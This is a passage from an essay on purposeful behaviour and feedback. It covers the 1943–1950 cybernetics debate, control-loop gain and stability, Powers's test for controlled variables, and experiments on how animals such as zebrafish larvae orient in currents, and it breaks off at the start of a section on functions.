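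A defender could say that the vulture actively tilts its wings, since its muscles run on food, and that only the climb is passive. The paper allows this division because it applies the criterion to one specific reaction at a time. But the vulture tilts its wings in order to climb, so the division leaves the purpose of the tilting on the passive side. Heylighen and Joslyn, who required a goal-directed system to do work, would have to accept that a very small amount of work is enough. An internal supply of energy is also not enough to make behaviour purposeful, because a clock has one and the paper denies that the clock's behaviour is purposeful.

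Others in the same circle soon gave up the criterion. The neurophysiologist McCulloch recalled that the early meetings on what came to be called cybernetics, the study of control and communication, had found that feedback depended crucially on information about the outcome of the action so far, not on the energy returned. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* he wrote that "considerations of energy were immaterial". If that is right, the vane can no longer be ruled out for lacking a battery, and anyone who wants to exclude it has to show that it lacks feedback.

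### The exchange of 1950

That depends on what feedback is, and the philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 paper had left its central terms too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that, on the paper's definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it, so a boulder in a river would qualify. He also noted that the paper never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, as the hands of a clock do. A stranded log is related to its gravel bar in this way too, so the term is little help in identifying goals.

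Taylor also restated negative feedback, writing that an object is under its control when the effects of the object's behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose what it is doing. The weathervane almost meets this definition, because the wind pushes it back when it overshoots. Only the word "indirectly" excludes it, and Taylor does not say in this restatement how indirect the effect has to be.

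Philosophy of Science (1950) printed Taylor's paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply and Taylor's rejoinder in a single issue. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes their best-known example, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked whether our analysis of the car's behaviour would differ in any important way if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a driver. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on "inner purpose" in cybernetics, describes two more examples from the reply. The goal of a sound-seeking torpedo is the source of the sound, and the goal of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that the designer's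 purposes have no bearing on whether the machine has a purpose.

The car example works well for the chase, since both cars would swerve when the man swerves, but it is weaker on what happens before the chase. A driver can know that he means to run the man down without watching himself do it, and Taylor observed in his rejoinder that people do not have to infer their own purposes from their behaviour. He also accepted that he should have offered his own account, and now gave one in terms of belief and desire. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor still doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes, because any state that a process reaches can be named as its end.

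Taylor added that the cybernetic thesis was not new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed an almost identical thesis more than thirty years earlier, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples. Perry's provisional definition in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* was closer to Taylor's, in that a purposeful action depends on its agreement with what the agent expects. *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), a short note in the same journal, complained that the whole discussion had overlooked psychology.

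Rózsahegyi also reports a later objection by the philosopher Israel Scheffler. If the goal is a final state, it lies in the future and cannot send signals now. The signals must therefore come from an object that already exists, such as the ship, and that object would have to be the goal. But the same lamp may attract one device and repel another, just as a ship's noise attracts the torpedo and repels the herring. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal must be a relation between the device and the object, and that the device's internal structure determines what the signals mean for it. This seems right, and it removes the puzzle about the future, because the lamp and the wiring that makes the device turn towards it both exist now.

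### How a control loop works

An autopilot that steers a yacht by compass shows the parts of a feedback loop. The sailor sets a course, which is the reference. The compass is the sensor. A circuit subtracts the compass heading from the course, and the difference is the error. A motor then moves the rudder by an amount that depends on the error. The yacht turns, which changes the compass heading and therefore the error.

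The gain of the loop is the amount of correction that each unit of remaining error produces. Suppose that a disturbance, such as a steady push from the waves, would turn the yacht d degrees off course if the rudder did nothing. With the pilot on, the yacht ends up e degrees off. If the gain is G, the rudder is then pushing it back by G·e degrees, so

e = d − G·e

and therefore

e = d/(1 + G)

If the waves alone would turn the yacht by 20°, a gain of 9 leaves an error of 2° and a gain of 99 leaves 0.2°, which is 1% of the disturbance. Some error always remains in a loop this simple, because without it there would be no correction. Many controllers avoid this remaining error by letting the correction build up for as long as any error lasts.

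A high gain also makes the loop insensitive to the quality of its parts. If a worn motor halves the gain from 99 to 49.5, the remaining error rises only from 1% of the disturbance to about 2%. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, exploited this in 1927. As *The Engineering of Purpose* relates, telephone cables under the ocean needed amplifiers that would work for perhaps twenty years without maintenance, but their vacuum tubes grew weaker every year. Black built in far more amplification than he needed and used negative feedback to give up most of it, so that the amplification that remained hardly changed as the tubes aged.

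A high gain can make the loop unstable. If the pilot makes the whole of its calculated correction before reading the compass again, then at a gain of 99 a yacht 1° off course gets a correction of 99°. This puts it 98° off on the other side, and the next correction is far larger. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, worked out how much such a loop must slow down. If each step covers only a fraction 1/(1 + G) of the distance to the calculated correction, where G is the gain, the yacht settles in one step. If the fraction reaches twice that, the yacht swings from side to side forever. At a gain of 99, these fractions are 1% and 2%.

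Rosenblueth and colleagues had noticed the same overcorrection in a hospital test. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, shows no obvious disorder at rest. When he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. A machine that overshoots a moving light and then overcorrects behaves in much the same way. They suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control feedback in voluntary movement.

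### Powers's test

William Powers, who spent much of his career applying control theory to psychology, argued that psychologists had misunderstood feedback loops by asking how a stimulus produces a response. A control system, he said, varies its output as needed to keep its input steady, so psychologists should look for the input being kept steady.

In Powers's experiments, a person watched a bar of light on a screen and moved a handle to keep it level with a row of dots. A computer added a slow random disturbance to the bar's position. The person could see the disturbance only through the bar movement that the handle had not cancelled. The bar stayed level with the dots to within about 2% of full scale. The handle's movement mirrored the disturbance, with a correlation normally above 0.99, while the correlation between the bar and the disturbance was normally below 0.1. Powers estimated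 the gain at 30 or more, which leaves an error of about 3%.

Powers then put four bars on the screen, each with its own disturbance, and connected the handle to all of them. The person silently chose one to hold still. To find out which, he calculated how much each bar would move if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared this with how much it actually moved. Three bars moved about as much as predicted, and the fourth hardly moved. His test for a controlled variable is whether it changes much less than predicted when it is disturbed.

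A stiff spring can pass this part of the test, even though it has no sensor and no reference. Suppose a certain push moves a lamp on a soft mounting by a distance d. If someone adds a spring G times as stiff as the mounting, the same push moves the lamp by d/(1 + G). This is the formula for the control loop, so the spring behaves as though it had a gain.

The wind does the same for a vane. Suppose the vane from the earlier example has a weak hairspring on its pivot that resists with 0.0075 N·m per radian and is relaxed when the vane lies along the wind line. A push that turns the vane 50° in still air will turn it only about half a degree in a wind of 5 m/s, as if it had a gain of 90. In a wind of 10 m/s the apparent gain is 360. Under a steady push, the vane stays slightly out of line for as long as the push lasts, whereas a controller that builds up its correction over time returns all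 the way. A simple proportional controller would also stay out of line.

Powers knew that resistance to disturbance was not enough to show control, so he added a check that the system senses the variable. When he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the person stopped controlling it, but covering the other bars made no difference. The check rules out the spring, which has nothing to cover. It does not rule out the vane, because sheltering its tail from the wind with a screen also stops its corrections. The cardboard removes only information, since the person's hand can still move the handle, but the screen also removes the force that turns the vane.

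Powers also showed that outward behaviour is a poor guide to what is inside. When he changed how the handle moved the bar, so that it had more effect in some positions than in others, the person's hand movements changed to match. A plot of handle against disturbance showed the properties of the connection and almost nothing about the person, because any good controller would have produced the same curve. To learn whether a thing senses its situation, an experimenter has to interfere with the sensing.

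### The same job by different means

Several machines do the work of a weathervane or an anchor by other means. The oldest used feedback long before the term existed. In the third century BC, Ktesibios, a mechanic in Alexandria, kept the water in his clock at a constant level with a device much like the float in a modern toilet tank. *The Engineering of Purpose* also lists the fantail, which turned windmills to face the wind in eighteenth-century England and Scotland.

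A fantail is a small wheel of blades at the back of a windmill's rotating cap, set at right angles to the main sails. When the mill faces the wind, the fantail is edge-on to it and stands still. When the wind shifts, the fantail spins, and gears slowly turn the cap until the fantail is edge-on again. A modern wind turbine carries a wind sensor on the housing behind its blades. A computer averages the readings, and if the turbine stays out of line for long enough, electric motors turn the housing back into the wind.

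Drilling ships and other vessels that must stay in one place often do so without an anchor. Satellite receivers measure the ship's position, a compass measures its heading, and a computer runs thrusters to cancel any drift. Long-distance sailors use a simpler device, wind-vane steering gear. In a common type, the sailor sets a small upright vane edge-on to the wind when the yacht is on course. If the yacht strays, the wind tips the vane to one side, and a linkage twists an oar that hangs in the water behind the boat. The water moving past swings the oar sideways with far more force than the wind put on the vane, and the oar pulls on lines that turn the tiller.

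| Device | What supplies the energy | What detects the error | Does the detecting part also do the moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weathervane | wind | nothing separate | yes |
| Windmill fantail | wind | the fan | yes, through gears |
| Wind turbine | electricity | wind sensor | no |
| Anchored vessel | wind and current | nothing separate | yes |
| Vessel on thrusters | fuel | satellite receiver and compass | no |
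| Yacht with steering gear | wind and passing water | small vane | no |

The steering gear has no battery and, like a soaring bird, controls only energy that stays outside it, so under the 1943 classification it is passive and therefore incapable of purpose. Yet it has a reference that the sailor can change, a sensor, and a large gain. It differs little from an electric autopilot that holds the same angle to the wind, except in where its power comes from.

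### Blowing on the sensor

One experiment distinguishes the turbine from the vane better than any measure of performance. Suppose the wind is from the west and a turbine is facing it. A technician screens the sensor from the wind and uses a small fan to blow air on it from 30° further north. The computer registers an error of 30°, and the motors turn the housing, which may weigh a hundred tonnes, until the error reads zero. The turbine now faces 30° away from the wind and, by a common rule of thumb, loses about a third of its power. If the technician had fixed the fan to the housing, so that it turned with the sensor, the error would have stayed at 30° and the turbine would have kept turning until a safety limit on cable twist stopped it.

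The jet of air from the fan produced a false reading, and the motors turned the turbine in response. The jet itself did not push the turbine round, so with the power off it would have produced the same reading but no movement.

A jet of air can also make a weathervane point the wrong way, but only by pushing it there. If the jet is too weak to overcome the friction in the bearing, the vane doesn't move. If the natural wind still reaches part of the tail, the two forces combine and the vane settles somewhere in between, as an anchored ship does between wind and current. The vane has no separate sensor, so a jet can't give it a false reading that causes something else to turn it. Bending the tail also makes the vane settle in the wrong position, by changing where the forces balance.

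The same distinction applies to ships. If a false satellite signal makes a vessel held in place by thrusters appear to be 50 metres east of its station, the thrusters will move it 50 metres west, and its instruments will then show it exactly in place. The same signal will not move an anchored ship unless someone on board acts on it. The yacht's steering gear behaves like the turbine. A small fan aimed at its vane would change the yacht's course, though the water would supply the force that turned the tiller.

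The fantail is one of Giancotti's intermediate cases, though it is closer to the imaginary vane with twenty gears than to the turbine. A jet of air on the fan alone would turn the mill away from the real wind, so in one sense the mill can be misled. But the fan is the motor as well as the sensor, so the jet would also have to drive the gears and the heavy cap.

The turbine's sensor is often a small weathervane, which the wind pushes like any other. Every sensor, including the eye, responds mechanically at some stage. But the small vane only gives a reading, like the one that guides a yacht's autopilot, and a separate source of power turns the turbine to face the wind.

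### What the thermostat leaves out

A room thermostat passes the experiment easily. It has a setting of 20°, a thermometer, and a switch that turns on the boiler when the thermometer reads too low. A candle placed below it will warm the thermometer and keep the boiler off while the room grows cold. If feedback were enough for goal-directed behaviour, the thermostat would be as good an example of it as the vulture.

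Powers stressed that a person sets an artificial controller's reference from outside, while processes inside an organism set its own. Rózsahegyi goes further and argues that nobody can explain why a machine pursues one state rather than another without mentioning the people who made or use it. Her argument works for the thermostat, since nothing in the device explains why the dial is set to 20° rather than 12°. It is less clear that her argument counts against machines in general, because one controller can set another's reference, and an animal did not choose the body temperature it maintains.

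The thermostat also has only one way to correct a low temperature, which is to switch on the boiler. If a window is open on a freezing night, it keeps the boiler running, and if the boiler is out of fuel, it keeps the switch closed. Like James's iron filings, it does not find a way around the obstacle. Feedback ensures that a system responds to error, but not that it searches for another response when the first one fails.

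Purposeful behaviour does not always need feedback along the way, either. The snake gets none once it has begun to strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to contradict themselves, since they say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback and then describe a kind that has none. They probably meant that signals from the goal must come at some time, if only while the snake takes aim. But then the snake guides its strike by information it has kept from a moment earlier, and a loop that compares a present reading with a fixed setting does not keep earlier readings.

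With the candle beside it, the thermometer reads 20° or more while the room freezes, and the boiler stays off, as it should at that reading. Powers held that a control system controls what it senses, and by that standard the thermostat has not failed. The householder wanted a warm room, but the device only ever kept its thermometer from falling below 20°. The misled turbine likewise brought its reading to zero, as it always does. To say that either machine made a mistake, we have to say that its goal was the temperature of the room or the direction of the wind, but nothing in the loop itself makes either of these the goal rather than the sensor reading.

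## Steering and being carried: experiments on living organisms

When a trout in a river faces upstream, the current may be turning it as the wind turns a vane, or the trout may be sensing the current and turning itself. The two can look the same from the bank. An engineer can read a turbine's wiring diagram to find out whether it senses the wind, but biologists have no such diagram for a trout, so they have to interfere with the fish or the water to find out which is happening.

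### Forced movements and trial movements

The physiologist Jacques Loeb thought that an insect has no more choice about walking towards a lamp than a plant has about bending towards a window. *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (Loeb, 1918) sets out this theory, which he had first proposed thirty years earlier. Most animals have matching left and right halves. If light falls more strongly on an insect's right eye, chemical reactions in that eye speed up and the muscles that turn the body to the right become tenser, so the insect turns right as it walks. Once it faces the light, both eyes receive the same amount, the muscles on the two sides pull equally, and it walks straight on. Loeb wrote that the animal "is forced to go where carried by its legs", although a layman sees will and purpose in its movement.

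If an experimenter blackens one eye of such an insect, it walks in circles, as do some animals with an injury on one side of the brain. Loeb also described burrowing marine worms in a dish that contained glass tubes but no sand. Within a day every tube held a worm, and the worms stayed there even in sunlight that rapidly killed them. This is good evidence that contact with a solid surface keeps a worm in place, whether or not staying benefits it. The glass and the light act as signals, and the animals respond with their own muscles rather than being held or pushed. Loeb's insect works much like the torpedo that compares the sound at two microphones, so his theory allows that animals sense their surroundings but denies that they choose how to respond.

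The American zoologist Herbert Jennings had already tested the theory on several groups of simple animals. His *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906) took the theory's central claim to be that a stimulus acts directly on the side of the body it reaches. But *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer covered with beating hairs, always turns towards the same side of its body, wherever the stimulus comes from. It usually reacts because conditions have changed as it swims, and it tries one direction after another until the irritation stops. Jennings called this the "method of trial".

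Jennings found one striking exception. An electric current makes the hairs on different parts of *Paramecium* work against each other, so that the cell seems to attempt two opposite things at once. He thought this showed how ineffective behaviour would be if the theory were true in general. He accepted that many animals with matching halves do turn directly towards a stimulus. But in the flatworm, which should have suited the theory perfectly, a turn requires several sets of muscles to act together, and the two sides do not act independently.

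Loeb replied that "selection of random movements" could not be put into the language of physics. He was wrong, because the rule "keep going while things improve, and turn at random when they get worse" is easy to state mathematically. It produces a biased random walk, which is how bacteria find food. Jennings was right that such a rule can direct an animal without any difference between its two sides, although this doesn't show that no animal steers as Loeb described.

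### Two lamps and a covered eye

Later biologists found both kinds of steering and devised experiments to distinguish them. Staddon describes several in *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, following a classification that the zoologists Fraenkel and Gunn published in 1940. Maggots crawl away from a light, swinging their heads from side to side. An experimenter can switch on a lamp directly overhead whenever a maggot turns one way and switch it off when the maggot turns the other way. The maggot heads for the side where it found darkness, even though the lamp is on neither side, so it must be comparing successive light levels.

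Pill-bugs compare the light at their two eyes at the same moment. If an experimenter places one midway between two equal lamps, it often walks between them until it is close, and only then turns towards one. An animal that steers by balancing the light at its two eyes goes round in circles if one eye is covered and light comes evenly from above. Hermit crabs head straight for one of the two lamps, though they may switch to the other on the way. Their eyes form images, which allows them to follow one lamp and ignore the other.

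Staddon gives a simple model of the balancing animal:

x = A·sin θ

dθ/dt = −B·x

Here θ is the angle between the animal's heading and the light, x is the difference in light between its two eyes, A depends mainly on how far apart the eyes are, and B is how fast the animal turns for a given difference. Together the equations give dθ/dt = −AB·sin θ. At small angles, a weathervane with thick grease in its bearing would obey an equation of the same form, so an observer could not tell the pill-bug from the vane using only a graph of heading against time.

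Covering one eye does distinguish them. It fixes x at a constant value, C, whatever the animal does. The animal keeps responding to this false reading by turning at a constant rate, −BC, so it walks in circles. Staddon calls this "opening the loop".

A small change to the model describes an ant that walks home by keeping the sun at a fixed angle:

dθ/dt = −B·x − K

The ant stops turning when sin θ = −K/(AB). If K is half of AB, it walks at 30° to the sun. A vane with a bent tail settles off the wind for the same mathematical reason. In the ant, however, K can change with the time of day, so the ant keeps its course as the sun moves.

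These tests need some care, because an animal may have more than one way of steering. A bee with one eye covered circles at first, but after a while it flies straight to the light. An experimenter who watched only briefly would conclude that bees can steer only by balancing their eyes.

### Why a drifting animal cannot feel the current

Sunlight pushes on an insect far too weakly to turn it, so experimenters can rule out the light's force as the cause of a turn. A current is harder to study because a fish can both sense it and be pushed by it. The main case is rheotaxis, in which an organism turns to face or follow a current.

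A fish drifting in open water soon moves with the water around it, as the log does, so no current flows past it. Passengers in a hot-air balloon feel no wind for the same reason, even when the balloon is travelling over the ground at 30 km/h. The vane's post and the vessel's anchor hold them in place, so air and water keep moving past them. Oteiza, Odstrcil and colleagues (2017) point out in *A novel mechanism for mechanosensory-based rheotaxis in larval zebrafish* that an animal adrift in a perfectly uniform current cannot detect it without some cue from outside the water.

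Animals that drift can still have some control over where they go. Chapman, Klaassen and colleagues (2011), in *Animal Orientation Strategies for Movement in Flows*, give the largest angle β by which a swimmer slower than the current can depart from the downstream direction:

sin β = (speed of the animal)/(speed of the current)

At half the speed of the current the limit is 30°, and at a fifth it is about 12°. An animal can also choose when to drift. Plaice rise into mid-water when the tide runs their way and wait on the seabed when it turns, which uses about 20% less energy than swimming continuously. They keep facing downstream even at night, though Chapman and colleagues say it is unknown how they do this. Some spiders travel on the wind by letting out silk. They cannot steer once airborne, but they can wait for suitable conditions before they let go.

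Loeb thought that fish face upstream in response to what they see. He relied on experiments by a researcher named Lyon, who put fish in a closed glass bottle and dragged it through the water. The water in the bottle travelled with the fish, so no current flowed over them, yet they lined up as they would in a stream. When the bottle was still, they swam in all directions. Fish in an aquarium also lined up against a moving sheet of striped paper. Loeb inferred that the fish were following the apparent movement of the bank, and reported that rheotaxis stopped altogether in the dark.

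The bottle experiment is convincing evidence that a moving scene can be enough to turn a fish, but it does not show that a fish needs one. Loeb's claim about darkness was wrong as a general rule, because many species face upstream in the dark.

### Zebrafish larvae in the dark

Oteiza and colleagues studied how zebrafish larvae swim against a current. They put larvae five to seven days old, one at a time, in a clear horizontal tube and used a plunger to drive water through it for about ten seconds at up to 0.8 cm/s. A camera filmed them by infrared light at 200 frames a second. The larvae turned to face the flow and swam against it, with or without anything to see.

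The team first ruled out some simpler explanations. The larvae lined up even when they were away from the walls, so they were probably not feeling their way by touch. To test whether the larvae felt the water speed up, the team mounted the whole apparatus on rails and jerked it along. The larvae did not line up, even at accelerations well above those in the main experiment.

The remaining cue was the difference in speed across the tube. Friction slows the water near the wall, so the flow is fastest in the middle. The team compared tubes 1.27, 2.22 and 4.76 cm wide to vary how steeply the speed changed. The larvae faced upstream and held their position better when this gradient was steeper, and did neither when there was no gradient.

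A gradient turns a floating larva just as it turns the log. Paralysed larvae spun when the team put them in the flow, so the water alone turned them but did not keep them facing upstream.

Larvae swim in short bursts separated by pauses. The team worked out a rule from 2,762 bursts by 13 fish. If the last burst took the larva into a weaker gradient, it swims more or less straight on. If the gradient got steeper, it tends to make a large turn in the direction the water is rotating.

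The geometry of the flow explains why this works. When the larva heads for the wall, its nose is in slower water than its tail, so the current carries the tail ahead and swings the nose upstream. The gradient also becomes steeper, so the larva adds a large turn in the same direction and ends up facing the current. When it heads for the middle, its nose is in faster water, and turning with the water would point it downstream. But the gradient becomes weaker, so the larva swims straight on. It therefore adds to the water's rotation mostly when this turns it upstream, whereas the current turns a paralysed larva upstream or downstream depending on its heading.

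To follow the rule, a larva needs to sense the rotation of the water. A theorem in mathematics, due to Stokes, shows how it could do so from its skin:

∮ V·ds = ∬ (∇×V)·da

V is the velocity of the water. The left side adds up the flow along the outline of the body, and the right side adds up the rotation of the water over the area inside that outline. The two are equal, so an animal that can feel the flow all along its sides has enough information to work out the rotation.

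Fish could do this with the lateral line, a set of small clusters of hair cells on the head and along the body that respond to moving water. The team destroyed these cells in 12 larvae by bathing them in copper sulphate for 85 minutes. Afterwards, the direction of the water's rotation had almost no effect on the direction of their large turns, and the larvae were much worse at facing upstream. Copper might have harmed them in other ways, but the team included only larvae that still swam steadily. The team also cut nerves in other larvae with a laser. Cutting the nerve from the tail impaired their orientation, but cutting the nerve from the head or an unrelated nerve made no significant difference. Damage on one side was about as harmful as damage on both, which is expected if the fish has to add up the flow around its whole body.

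Finally, the team simulated a particle that followed the rule, and it too went upstream, even in moderately turbulent water. The simulation used turning angles from the real larvae, so it shows that the rule is sufficient for swimming upstream, but not that a larva's brain calculates anything like the integral above. As a side effect, the rule gradually moves the larva away from the walls to the middle of the tube, where the flow is strongest and the cue disappears. The team suggests that the rule suits animals that live in small streams or near the shore, where there are strong gradients almost everywhere.

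The rule combines ideas from both sides of the old dispute. The larva compares conditions before and after each burst, much as Jennings's *Paramecium* does, but the direction of its turn depends on the direction of the stimulus, as Loeb would have expected.

### Turned upstream without sensing

Several other experiments found that fish with a damaged lateral line still face upstream in the dark if the water moves fast enough. The fish might be using touch or their sense of balance. Porfiri, Zhang and Peterson (2022), in *Hydrodynamic model of fish orientation in a channel flow*, propose that the water could turn them without any sensing. They were responding partly to other biologists' question of whether fish ever turn upstream by a passive mechanism like a wind vane's. "Passive" here means that the turning does not depend on sensing, though the fish still swims by its own power.

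Their model represents the fish as a pair of tiny whirlpools that spin in opposite directions and drive each other forward. The fish disturbs the water, and the channel walls alter the disturbed flow so that it turns the fish towards the nearer wall, an effect earlier models had left out. The gradient in the current also turns the fish. A fish that strays from the middle while swimming upstream turns back towards it, but one that strays while swimming downstream turns further towards the wall.

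Downstream swimming is therefore always unstable in the model. Upstream swimming is stable if the effect of the current is stronger than the effect of the walls. For a fish with no sensing, this happens when

U·ε/v > (π⁴/32)·(r/h)²

U is the speed of the current in the middle of the channel, ε is the fraction by which it is slower at the walls, v is the fish's swimming speed, r is roughly the size of its tail beat, and h is the width of the channel. For a tail beat of 1 cm in a channel 10 cm wide, where the water at the walls is 10% slower, the current must be faster than about 30% of the fish's swimming speed. In a channel twice as wide, 8% would be enough. Feedback from the lateral line lowers the threshold further.

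The fish in this model is only weakly stable. It keeps weaving from side to side about the upstream direction, like a vane with a damping ratio of 0, whereas an ordinary vane's swings die away. Some real fish do weave across a channel in the dark, which modestly supports the model.

The reviewers of the first version of *Hydrodynamic model of fish orientation in a channel flow* had serious doubts, which the journal eLife published. One saw a large gap between the simplified model and the biology, and objected that real fish do not orient without any of their senses. Another thought the pair of whirlpools was unsuitable for modelling small animals that swim in bursts, which would rule out zebrafish larvae, and found the comparison with published experiments mostly inconclusive. Porfiri and his co-authors largely accepted this last criticism, moved the comparison to an appendix and softened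 their claims. They also added a detailed simulation of the water around a 7.3 cm fish, which agreed well with the simpler model.

That simulation supports the model's account of the flow around a steadily swimming fish, but it does not test whether the flow turns the fish upstream. As Porfiri and colleagues acknowledge, no experiment on live animals has tested this either, because such a test would mean removing every relevant sense without impairing the animal's ability to swim. They suggest using a robotic fish that beats its tail but has no sensors. Until someone does this, the model is best read as a warning that a fish without a lateral line may still face upstream without using any other sense.

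### A dead trout, a prawn and a bacterium

An experiment with a dead fish showed that a fish's body can propel itself upstream without any sensing. When a river flows past a post, whirlpools break away from its left and right sides in turn and form a regular trail downstream. In *Passive propulsion in vortex wakes*, Beal, Hover and colleagues (2006) placed a dead fish in such a trail behind a cylinder. The whirlpools bent its limp body back and forth, and when their rhythm suited the body's flexibility, the fish moved upstream. It was well outside the region where the cylinder's suction could have pulled it along. The current supplied all the energy, and the body turned enough of it into thrust to overcome drag.

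Live trout also use such wakes. Liao (2004), in *Neuromuscular control of trout swimming in a vortex street*, recorded the electrical activity of their muscles as they held their place behind a cylinder. The trout weaved between the whirlpools with much less muscle activity than in ordinary swimming, and most of what remained was near the front of the body, which suggests that small corrections begin at the head. The water therefore produces much of a movement that looks like strenuous swimming, but the trout still has to find the wake and stay in the right part of it. Beal, Liao and colleagues, in *Passive energy extraction in the wake of bluff objects by fish*, attribute the energy saving to the fish's manoeuvrability and lateral line as well as to the whirlpools.

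An experiment with a magnet shows the contrast even more clearly. A prawn balances using small grains that press on nerve endings in its ears. It loses the grains when it moults and replaces them with sand. Loeb describes how the physiologist Kreidl gave moulting prawns iron particles instead. When he held a magnet above a prawn and to its right, the prawn turned to the left and downwards. The magnet pulled only on the iron, and the prawn's muscles turned its body, much as the motors of the misled turbine turned its housing.

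Some bacteria contain a chain of magnetic crystals, so a magnetic field, such as a magnet's or the earth's, turns the whole cell like a compass needle. Dead cells also line up with the field, but they do not swim. Living cells swim along the field lines by rotating their flagella. Many species also sense oxygen, and its level affects which way they swim along the lines.

Mammalian sperm have been harder to classify. They tend to swim upstream near a surface. According to the passive explanation, the head lies in the slow fluid next to the surface while the beating tail reaches into faster fluid, which sweeps the tail downstream and leaves the head pointing upstream. The surface acts like a weathervane's post. Some physiologists have argued instead that the turning requires calcium to enter the tail through a particular channel, and experiments on mouse sperm seemed to support this. But human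 sperm without a working version of this channel still turn upstream, which favours the passive explanation, at least in humans.

### What each manipulation can show

These studies rely on four main ways of interfering with an organism.

| Manipulation | Examples | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill or immobilise it | dead trout, dead magnetic bacteria, paralysed zebrafish | which movements outside forces can produce alone | what the living animal adds |
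| Remove or block a sense organ | copper-treated zebrafish, insects with one eye covered | whether the organ contributes to the turning | whether the treatment did other damage, and whether another sense can take over |
| Alter the body | iron grains in a prawn's ear, a robotic fish without sensors | which physical features the movement depends on | whether an unaltered animal moves in the same way |
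| Set cues in conflict | two lamps, a dragged bottle, a magnet against gravity | which cue the animal follows when they disagree | whether it can use the other cue alone |

The failure of dead sperm to swim upstream is not evidence that living sperm sense the current, because killing a sperm stops its swimming as well as any sensing. Under the passive explanation, a sperm must still swim to stay near the surface and make headway, even though the water sets its direction. Poisoning only the sense organ would be a better test, but researchers would have to be sure they had identified the right one.

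An animal may have more than one way of keeping its balance. Loeb reports that crustaceans can lose all the grains from their ears and still keep their balance, because they use their eyes. Blinding alone also had little effect. Only animals that had lost both their sight and their balance organs clearly became disoriented, so an experimenter who removed one organ at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered.

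Experiments that damage the body can mislead in the opposite direction. Staddon notes that animals which steer by balancing the light reaching their two eyes still find the light after losing some of their legs, only more slowly, and he attributes this to feedback. He is probably right, but the result alone does not establish it, because a weathervane that has lost half its tail also still turns into the wind, only more slowly.

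Most of these organisms are partly carried and partly steering, so classifying the whole animal as one or the other can be wrong even if the experiment is sound. Biologists have to find out separately what turns it, what drives it forward and what determines when it moves. A map of a migrating plaice's route would show the fish going roughly where the tide goes, but only a record of its depth would show that it had spent every other tide on the seabed.

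## Function: what a behaviour is for

The function of a thing or a behaviour is what it is for. Biologists would probably say that the function of a plaice's use of the tide is to carry the fish between its feeding and spawning grounds while using little energy. A depth record shows how the fish uses the tide, but not what the behaviour is for.

Having a function is different from having a goal. A chair's function is to support whoever sits on it, but it has no goal. A child who hops home on one foot to avoid the cracks in the pavement has a goal, although the hopping may have no function. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, makes a similar distinction between purposive explanations, which attribute an active pursuit of some end, and functional ones, which imply something more passive.

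The weathervane, the anchored vessel and the drifting log all respond mechanically, but they differ in function. Someone made the vane to show the wind's direction. A crew anchored the vessel to keep it in one place. The log fell into the river when a bank collapsed, and nobody made it or put it there.

A function also sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, points out that a thing's function is what it ought to do, which may differ from what it does or even could do. The American inventor Samuel Langley built an apparatus to launch his aeroplane. It failed, and according to Bauer the laws of physics made success impossible, but its function was still to launch the aeroplane. Similarly, the function of a vane with a bent tail is to point into the wind, although it never does. The thermostat beside the candle has failed too, because the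 householder installed it to warm the room. Neither persistence nor the feedback loop could explain why these are failures.

### Wright's account

The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed the most influential theory of function in the 1970s. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's 1973 article with reorienting the debate, and regards much of the later work as a refinement of it, including work by people who resist that description. Wright also gave a formula for behaviour, which Trusted quotes:

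S does B for the sake of G if and only if

(i) B tends to bring about G, and

(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998) also attributes the same formula to the philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who argued with Rosenblueth and Wiener). Under Wright's very similar formula, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z.

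The formula avoids the old puzzle of how a future event could cause a present one, because it does not treat the goal as a cause. On this account, the behaviour occurs because behaviour of this kind tends to lead to the goal, and that can be true before anyone reaches it.

Design is one way to satisfy the "because" clause. A blacksmith knows that a pointer with a large tail turns into the wind, and makes one for that reason. If such pointers did not turn into the wind, this one would not be on the roof. So the vane turns for the sake of showing the wind's direction.

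Whether an anchored vessel's swing has a function depends on why its crew anchored it by the bow. Sailors usually do so because a boat held there turns to face the waves, and a bow handles waves better than a stern does. If that was the crew's reason, the swing has a function. If they used the bow only because the anchor was stored there, the anchoring has a function but the swing is a side effect.

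Drifting tends to bring the log to the sea, but the log does not drift for that reason. It would drift just the same if the river ended in a lake. The philosopher Hausman discusses a boulder that rolls persistently to the bottom of a hill. He denies that the hillside is organised to direct the boulder, arguing that the details of the hill's structure do not explain the boulder's persistence. This argument works less well for a river, whose bed does explain much of the log's route. Wright's formula gives a better reason to deny that the riverbed is organised to direct the log, since carrying logs to the sea is not why the bed has its shape.

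Suppose that a timber company rolls an identical log into the same river because the current will take it to a sawmill at the mouth. The two logs may float side by side and pass the same rocks, but only the journey of the company's log has a purpose. An observer could film both journeys in full without finding this difference.

### How selection satisfies the formula

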